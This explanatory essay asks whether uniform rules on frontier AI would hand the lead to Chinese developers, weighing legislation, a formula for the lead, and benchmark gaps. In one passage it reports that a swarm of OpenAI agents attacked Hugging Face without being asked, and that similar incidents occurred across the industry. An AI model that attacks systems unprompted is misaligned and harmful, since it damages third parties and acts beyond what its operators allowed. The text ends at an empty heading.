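# Would uniform American or European rules on frontier AI hand the lead to Chinese developers?

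## The claim and what must be known to judge it

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models trail the American ones by some months. Governments in the United States and Europe have adopted or proposed rules that would make frontier developers test their models, secure them, or wait before building the next one. Critics object to nearly all of these rules on the grounds that they don't bind Chinese companies, which will take the lead while American or European companies are held back.

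Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models, and Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient in developing them. Export controls are American and allied restrictions on selling advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines to China, and they limit the compute available there. An open-weight model has parameters (the numbers set during training) that anyone can download, run and modify. Neither its developer nor a regulator can recall it after release.

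### The claim at work

In May 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order dealt with government testing of new models, among other things. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". He signed a slimmer version two weeks later. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, cites this as an example of an argument he expects to hear against every stronger measure. He thinks the argument is mistaken because China nearly caught up under heavier AI rules than any other country's.

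This argument is older than that order. In January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not. Announcing a hearing that year, Senator Ted Cruz warned against saddling developers with "European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law professor's attack on this way of thinking, collects both remarks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta went further in August 2026. Any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", he wrote, "could add significant risk to American leadership while letting foreign models race ahead" (quoted in The Patriot Post, *AI*, 2026).

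An opponent of regulation can grant that the rule would make American models safer and still object that it would slow the companies it binds. The American lead is short, the argument goes, so even a modest delay would use up a good part of it. Chinese developers would keep their pace, and if they took the lead, the United States would lose a military advantage and most of its say over how anyone builds the technology. It couldn't count on catching up, because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, so a developer that gets ahead may pull away. Abiri cites a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for the view that the first country to lead in AI gains advantages that compound until nobody can overcome them. If that is right, a one-month delay now would eventually put American developers more than a month behind where they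 would have been.

### Amodei's limit

One proponent of the claim is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he called the argument that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he had concluded that developers must slow down anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI now speeds up the building of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposes first placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout, at a pace that lets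 safety work keep up.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) summarises this limit in *The Race to What?* and accepts part of it, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

Amodei's limit changes "we must not slow down" to "we must not slow down by more than so many months", which can be checked. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in a second essay, dated 30 November 2026, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The shortest delay he hopes for, a year, is therefore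 about as long as the longest lead he reports. Unless the lead grows or Chinese developers also slow down, the United States will get less time than he wants.

### Abiri's reply

Abiri rejects the bargain altogether. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race, and he argues that this belief depends on three assumptions all being true. The first is that the speed gained through deregulation produces a lasting lead. The second, which he confusingly calls "low drag", is that rules slow developers enough to matter in the race. The third is that arriving first adds more to national security than hasty, unsupervised deployment takes away.

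He cites measurements to argue against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare rival models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing infrastructure. Methods spread through published research, open models, leaks and people who change jobs. But his figures stop in early 2025, and Sheehan, who shares his conclusion, writes that American companies have since regained some of their advantage.

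The evidence that rules cause little delay is thinner, and most of it comes from other industries. British financial firms in a supervised testing scheme were authorised 40 percent faster than usual. California's emission rules helped to create Tesla. Abiri cites a survey as early evidence on AI, but it concerns investors in digital assets. His pharmaceutical example weakens his case. The median review of a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, but even ten months may be longer than the American lead in AI. None of this evidence shows how many months a particular rule would delay a frontier developer.

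Abiri's weakest step comes earlier, where he moves from "leads are short" to "leads are not worth protecting". He concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, and his opponents believe it would. Each month also matters more when the lead is short, since one month is a twelfth of a one-year lead but a sixth of a six-month lead. Abiri's evidence better supports the claim that a rule that slows American progress will also slow Chinese progress to some extent. If American advances reach Chinese developers within months, then Chinese progress depends partly on American progress.

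### One company's restraint and a rule for all

Much of what people say about the disadvantages of slowing down concerns a company that slows down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that every week one developer holds back, its rivals can release something better and win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI accounted for this problem in its safety framework in 2025 by reserving the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

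In the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back general release of new frontier models. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", which is true relative to other American companies, since they are rarely more than a few months apart. But Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, so six weeks is only between an eighth and a quarter of that gap.

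A uniform domestic rule, meaning a legal duty that binds every frontier developer in a jurisdiction, removes the first of those disadvantages, because if all American developers lose six weeks, none of them gains on another. The remaining competitive objection is that foreign developers, in practice Chinese ones, could gain ground. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder cited by Freedom Bunker, has a different objection. He fears that large incumbents would write the rules and shut everyone else out. That may be a good reason to oppose a rule, but it doesn't depend on competition from China.

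### The sum

The claim about China is at bottom a claim about a difference between two moving things, and a short formula keeps track of what moves:

L′ = L − d + c + e

All the terms are in months of progress, at the pace that held before the rule.

**L** is today's lead in months. If the best Chinese model now does about as well as the best American model did eight months ago, L is 8. This measure is rougher than it looks. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead refers to, since one country may be ahead in mathematics and the other in factory robots. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks months are the wrong measure because the real American advantage is about nine times as much compute. Months are still useful because a legislator can compare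 them with the delay that a rule causes.

**d** is the development delay, the months of progress that developers bound by the rule lose because it slows their research or training. Suppose a law makes every American developer stop its large training runs for three months while inspectors check security. Researchers continue smaller experiments during the pause, so the companies end up only two months behind where they would have been, and d is 2. If a company merely withholds a finished model from the public while it builds the next one, d may be close to zero. Zuckerberg's warning was about releases, so it does not by itself establish any development delay.

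**c** is the knock-on delay, the progress that Chinese developers lose because the rule leaves them less American work to follow. The best-documented way of following is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where the rider behind the leader meets less wind. Drafting also includes reusing methods that others have proved and buying training data after the price has dropped. If the two-month delay in the example means that Chinese developers get their next American model later and lose a month of progress as a result, c is 1. ChinaTalk gives a more extreme case for release delays. If drafting is worth six months to China and American companies hold their models back for an extra six, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models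 to learn from, and the balance may hardly change.

**e** stands for the months gained or lost through other policies adopted with the rule. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants his slowdown to come with tighter chip controls, protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation. If the law in the example also stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and this delays them by a month, e is 1. If Congress wins votes for the law by allowing chip sales that speed Chinese developers up by three months, e is −3.

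If the lead L is 8, the first version of the law leaves it at 8 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. The version with the chip sales reduces it to 8 − 2 + 1 − 3 = 4.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two requests are arithmetically compatible, because the slowing belongs in d and the widening in e. But the months in e may never arrive, since smugglers move chips and thieves may copy models. A chip control that Congress would have passed anyway belongs in L, because the rule did not cause it.

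Under this formula, Chinese developers pull ahead when L′ falls below zero, that is, when d is greater than L + c + e. Amodei's limit, "Slow down only by as much as the lead", is the special case in which c and e are both zero. If Chinese developers draft, the true limit is looser than his.

Many rules slow work continuously, so their effect grows over time. A rule that slowed American progress by a tenth would set American developers back 1.2 months by the end of its first year and 2.4 by the end of its second. If Chinese developers kept to the old pace, and c and e were zero, that rule would erase an eight-month lead in 80 months. A rule that halved the pace of American progress would erase it in 16. Anyone who claims that a rule "hands China the lead" should therefore give a date as well as a number.

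### A smaller lead, a lost lead and the question of care

Zuckerberg's sentence combines two different outcomes. A rule adds risk to American leadership if L′ is smaller than L, but foreign models race ahead only if L′ is negative. Shrinking the lead from eight months to six would do real harm, because the United States would have less time to repair its software before Chinese developers reach the same hacking ability, and less margin for the next mistake. But the United States would still be ahead, so evidence that a rule would shorten the lead does not show that the rule would end it.

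Losing the lead could be bad for two different reasons, which people tend to mix. Amodei writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they escape those risks they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. The first reason is about safety, and it holds only if the developers who gain are less careful than those who lose, for example because they have worse testing, safeguards or security, or weaker legal oversight. Amodei assumes that they are, but the incident that persuaded him to slow down began at an American company, and he writes that similar, less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second reason is about power, and it would hold even if Chinese developers were the most cautious in the world.

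## Identify whom the rule binds and what it delays

How long a rule delays AI development depends mostly on whom its text binds and what it bars them from doing until they comply. Most American rules on frontier AI require developers to publish, report and submit to audits while training continues. A few proposals would stop the training. Opponents argue that both kinds would hand the lead to Chinese developers, though only a rule that stops training is sure to delay development.

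### Release delay and development delay

A release delay keeps a finished model off the market while development continues, so it slows research little or not at all. Release delays also don't accumulate. If a law makes every company wait 30 days between finishing a model and selling it, the public is still 30 days behind after ten models, not 300. Delays to development do accumulate, because postponing research also postpones everything that builds on it.

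A release delay can also delay development, most directly if it covers internal use. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a rule that kept a finished model from a company's own engineers would slow research immediately. It therefore matters how the rule defines "deploy". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but excludes doing so mainly for development or evaluation. A waiting period tied to that definition would let the engineers keep using the model. The company would still lose some revenue and user feedback, but it would save the compute needed to serve customers.

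### Who has to obey

California's SB 53, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, all define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All three place heavier duties on bigger companies. SB 53 and SB 315 set the cutoff for those duties at $500 million in annual revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* classifies companies mainly by spending. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and a "very large" one at least $10 billion, and each category also has a revenue test.

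These definitions don't exempt foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act would bind any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, which appears to include a Chinese company with American customers. New York's RAISE Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service.

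The burden would still be uneven in practice, because a Chinese developer that builds a comparable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would escape all of it. The definitions count the original training run and later fine-tuning, but they don't explicitly include the compute used to train a stronger model whose outputs the developer copied, so distillation could help a follower stay under the threshold.

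Enforcement is uneven too. American officials can fine a Chinese company that has assets in Illinois, and perhaps stop it selling there, but they can't inspect a training run in Hangzhou. A rule that applies when a model is sold can therefore bind both American and Chinese developers in the American market, while a rule that applies to training binds only the developers American officials can reach. Neither kind of rule has much effect on a Chinese company selling in Brazil or Indonesia, where its American competitor would still have to follow American law.

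### What has to wait

On 1 December 2026 the main American rules and proposals stood as follows.

| Rule | Status | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Nothing, if the report is ready by release day |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nothing, once the developer has filed a statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | Nothing, if the report is ready by release day |
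| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Release to trusted partners, by up to 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee, sponsor rewriting it | Normally nothing; training, internal use or release under an emergency order |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split up | Nothing, if disclosures are ready by release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill from 2025, not law | Release, until the government has tested the model |
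| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill from September 2026, not law | Advanced development, until a new agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Planned | Models capable of improving themselves, until safeguards exist |

The three state laws overlap so much that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard". In California and Illinois, a developer must publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" its release. A system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models, meets this requirement if it contains the required information. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. California allows 15 days for reporting a serious incident, and Illinois allows 72 hours.

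New York has the same 72-hour limit. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must also file a statement about their identity and ownership before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state. A new state office can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the burden could grow without another vote in the legislature.

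Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An outside auditor will check once a year whether a developer has followed the law, including the developer's own safety plan, and the developer will have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The audit section does not require developers to delay releasing a new model until the auditor has finished.

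These laws can cause delay in one way, by requiring large developers to comply with the plans they publish. If a company's plan commits it to stop training when a model reaches some dangerous ability, the state can enforce that commitment. But the company can change the plan, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A plan that lets the company relax its precautions when a competitor does, as OpenAI's has since 2025, gives the state less to enforce. The laws would mostly delay developers that would otherwise have broken a commitment without telling anyone.

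The June executive order can delay releases but doesn't restrict development. It creates a voluntary programme in which developers give the government early access to new models. Sheehan describes it as testing in the 30 days before public release. Lawyers at Holland & Knight (2026) and in A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) read the order as allowing the government up to 30 days' access before a model goes to "trusted partners", who may get it ahead of the public. On that reading, the government could finish testing before the planned public launch. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) still advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period. Some of this testing already happens under a voluntary Commerce Department programme, according to Insurance Journal's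 *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

The version that Trump declined to sign in May set a 90-day period, according to Sheehan. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Even if every American company had joined and used all 90 days, their researchers could have kept working throughout. Only the public release of each model would have been delayed, by up to three months, though that matters to customers and to anyone defending a computer network.

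### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

The FRONTIER Act could delay a company's development work, though its routine duties probably wouldn't delay it much. It forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The developer need only list names, addresses, owners and contacts in the statement and pay a fee, although the ban reads like a requirement for a licence to train. Very large developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether they are controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The regulations that will set minimum requirements for these assessments don't exist yet, so any estimate of how long the assessments would take is a guess.

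The exception is an emergency power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. Together, they could stop work on a model for about four and a half months before any renewal. But the order would apply to one developer, while its American rivals carried on. Even if that developer were the leader, the American lead would shrink at most to that of the next-best American company, which is rarely more than a few months behind.

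The bill's backers promise to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive", in a press release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its other lead sponsor. That promise is believable for the paperwork, but it can't be true of an emergency order, because the purpose of such an order is to stop something.

The bill may not pass in its current form. Its safety rules began as part of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would have required audits every six months for companies with over $500 million in revenue (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The sponsors split that draft into eleven bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, and Obernolte hoped for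 a hearing in November.

Trahan is now rewriting it, perhaps without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also make developers disclose their work on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI, with little human involvement) and submit it to audits. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress sits in January will have to start again. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but with about 60 percent of the House and 56 of 100 senators, they would need Republican votes to override a veto.

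### Proposals that would stop releases or training

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the fine for not complying at at least $1 million a day.

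How long such a test delays a model depends on what happens when the testers run late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, discusses another proposal that would require CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI models, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI couldn't block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Legislators could compare the maximum delay under such a deadline with the lead. Without a deadline, a shortage of government testers could hold up every company for months.

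The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Nobody knows how long that would take. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, which some current models arguably have, so which models it covers depends largely on whether a model must meet all the criteria or only some.

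Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would slow research because AI already does part of that work, and the delay would grow as AI did more of it. Trahan's audits would also cover automated research, but they would let it continue and mostly add reports.

A cap on compute would also affect development. Halving the compute allowed for the largest training run wouldn't necessarily halve progress, since a company could use the remaining compute for smaller experiments and work on better methods. A cap on all the compute a company uses for research would leave it fewer ways to compensate.

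### What compliance costs

A rule can also slow development by using up money or staff. In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

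So about 94 percent of the figure concerns how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI, not how quickly OpenAI or Google can build a better model. The figure also covers state AI laws in general. Wagener's analysis counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, while three states have passed frontier safety laws. The money would go to the Treasury, so a legislator can't use the figure to estimate what SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act costs a developer. If Wagener is right that a patchwork of state laws slows adoption, that would be a reason to prefer one federal rule.

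A company that spends $10 billion on AI development in three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, spends about $9 million a day. The largest fine in New York's law, $3 million for a repeat violation, equals about eight hours of that spending. The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would cover. If those five had split CAISI's whole budget equally, each would have paid $20 million a year, or 0.6 percent of what a company at the $10 billion threshold spends annually on development.

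Staff time is probably a tighter constraint than money, because auditors need help from people who understand the models, and companies can't quickly hire more of them. If compliance took 2 percent of a developer's research effort and progress fell in proportion, the developer would lose about a week a year. The 2 percent is invented, but on the same assumption, a rule of this kind would have to take a quarter of all research effort to cause a delay of three months a year. A critic who expects that much delay should be able to say which duties would cause it.

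A rule's burden should include only the work it adds, and companies that already publish system cards and have outsiders test their models would do much of the required work without a law. Any state duties that a federal rule replaces should be subtracted from its burden. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties in its field, but Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The revision would therefore save developers less state compliance work than the original bill.

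### Lost sales, investors and relocation

A release delay postpones revenue that helps pay for the next model. This helps Chinese developers only if American companies cut back on research because of the lost income, or if their customers switch to Chinese models. Under a uniform rule, customers can't get a newer model from another American company, but they can keep using the ones already on sale. With a wait of 30 days and a public lead of several months, the best model on the market would still be American. Customers who choose a Chinese open-weight model because it is cheap had that reason before the rule. Longer waits are riskier, especially outside the United States, and a rule that held models back for longer than the public lead would let Chinese companies sell better models than American companies could.

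Investors might also move their money, and researchers might leave. Sheehan argues that capital, talent and compute matter far more than policy, and that American companies have much more capital and compute than Chinese ones. This is an expert's judgement about light rules, and we can infer little from it about how investors would react to an open-ended ban on training. He also reports that when Beijing imposed registration and testing on generative AI in 2023, some companies gave it up for industrial uses. Heavy rules can drive companies out of a field, although in that case enough strong ones stayed for China to largely catch up.

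Moving abroad would do little to free a company from most of these rules. New York's law applies to models that a company deploys in the state, wherever it built them, and the FRONTIER Act would cover a developer that sells to Americans from London or Singapore. To avoid both laws, a company would have to give up its American customers. In Colorado, xAI sued over a broad state AI law, Broadband Breakfast reports, and the state replaced the law before any court ruled. One lawsuit is weak evidence, but it suggests that companies have easier ways to resist a rule than moving abroad.

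A ban on training, by contrast, might leave developers no way to continue the work except by moving it abroad. They would need a country that had enough chips and electricity and wouldn't impose its own ban. Moving to Europe would bring them under the EU's AI Act. If they found such a country, the United States would lose jobs and legal control over the models, but Chinese developers would gain only if they obtained the research, the staff or the chips.

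## Measure the American lead in months

Estimates of the American lead published in 2026 range from no lead to about nine months, and some of those furthest apart are for the same model. Most of the disagreement is about which tests to use, which models to count, and whether to express the lead in months or percent.

### From a test score to a lag

An analyst can measure the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes an index that combines many tests on one scale. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 144 in late March of that year, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in mid-April. American developers therefore passed Qwen's level between those dates, which puts Qwen three to four months behind.

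By mid-December the lag had grown to eight months, because three leading Chinese models released in the following months (Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2) scored about the same as Qwen had in July. The lag is the time since American models passed that level, so it grows by a month every month until a Chinese developer releases something better, and then it drops. An estimate made in the week of a big Chinese release therefore shows the lag near its lowest point.

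The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach the level of today's best American model. The two gaps can change separately. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of other models. The backward-looking gap didn't change, because American developers had passed the Chinese level long before. But Chinese developers now had further to go, so the forward-looking gap grew. It is also less certain, because estimating it takes a forecast.

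L in the formula is the backward-looking gap, which, like d, is measured in months of American progress. The forward-looking gap is more useful for estimating how long a Chinese company will take to match a particular dangerous ability.

### Epoch's index

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch's index has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. This series ends in December 2025.

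The average is more reliable than any single measurement. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-235B Thinking's score a margin of error of about three points either way. According to Epoch, American models have raised the top score by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points equals about two and a half months of progress, which is a large error when the lag is only three or four months.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This isn't quite a comparison of countries, since some American models are open-weight and some Chinese ones are closed, but the best open-weight models of the year have mostly been Chinese. The same comparison gives a gap of eight points, which Chinese developers would need about seven months to close at the longer-run pace of 14 points a year. The two estimates probably differ because American progress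 in 2026 came in jumps, so the leaders gained eight points in roughly four months.

### CAISI's tests

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. Its method, item response theory, comes from the design of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It gives equal weight to five subjects, so three mathematics tests together count for as much as one hacking test. Its trend over time uses 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and 35 models.

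CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an American model that had performed about as well as DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

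The individual tests give very different impressions of the gap.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
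| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% | 39 |

The mathematics tests use high school competition problems, and both models get nearly all of them right, so a lead could hardly show. The two software tests are more revealing. SWE-Bench Verified uses published problems from well-known open-source projects, and DeepSeek's model trails by seven points. PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, and DeepSeek's model trails by 34 points. GPT-5.5 does about equally well on both, so PortBench isn't simply harder. A natural suspicion is that DeepSeek trained its model on the published problems, or on material very like them, though CAISI's scores can't prove it.

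The hacking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32 percent score from only some of the challenges and no other test covers hacking.

By the summer the gap was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model, released in June, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking it matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Hacking had the widest gap in points but a shorter lag than the overall one, because American models had improved at it so fast that a model only a few months behind could score far lower. Opus 4.6 solved 46 percent of the challenges in the table's last row, and GPT-5.5, which CAISI had tested by the end of April, solved 71 percent.

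### The findings of near parity

Other measurements from 2026 show almost no gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports several of them. Stanford University's AI Index found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put the gap at around 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg's earlier figures as 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months since. His first figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's maximum of 14 months since 2023, and the China Daily article gives no method for the second.

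Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Arena users ranked it above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). It also beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* concluded that America's commanding lead was "gone".

Kimi K3, the subject of a two-week argument about whether China had caught up, led at building web pages but did much worse on other tests. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but scaling01 points out that 24 covered vision and agentic work (long tasks done with tools) and none covered hacking. On Epoch's FrontierMath, whose problems are far harder than those in the school competitions, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Using Epoch's method and the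 early results, scaling01 estimated an overall lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the worst outcome for a victim, running any code the attacker likes, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which no open-weight model may have been able to do a few months earlier.

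### How 3 percent can be several months

A year of progress raises scores by only a few percent on many scales. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index in November 2025, and Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, less than 6 percent lower. American developers gain 14 points a year, so the 8.7-point gap equals seven and a half months of progress. A 3 percent gap would equal four months.

The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the same gap would shrink to less than 1 percent, though the models' abilities would be unchanged. Epoch's rate for converting a gap into months doesn't apply to Stanford's or Bloomberg's percentages, because their scales are spaced differently. But a legislator can't tell from "3 percent" alone whether the lead is one month or six.

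Point gaps can also understate a lead on tests where models already score close to the maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by an average of two points on CAISI's three mathematics tests, but CAISI places it eight months behind.

Even broad indexes give different estimates of the lead. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind in July, and the trends suggested that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On Epoch's index, the trend lines never crossed. Agentic tasks and short coding problems then made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis score, and Chinese developers are good at both. Epoch's index is the better guide for judging a frontier rule because it accounts for how hard each test is and depends less on someone's choice of weights.

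Graham Webster, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Stanford, doubts that any single number can measure the lead. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* he argues that a lead is a set of tasks that a user can do with one country's models and not the other's. By that definition China has a lead too, because someone who needs to run a strong model on their own machines without the developer's permission may find that only a Chinese one is good enough. This fairly describes what customers face, but the claim about regulation concerns the most capable models, and L measures only those.

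### The trouble with private tests

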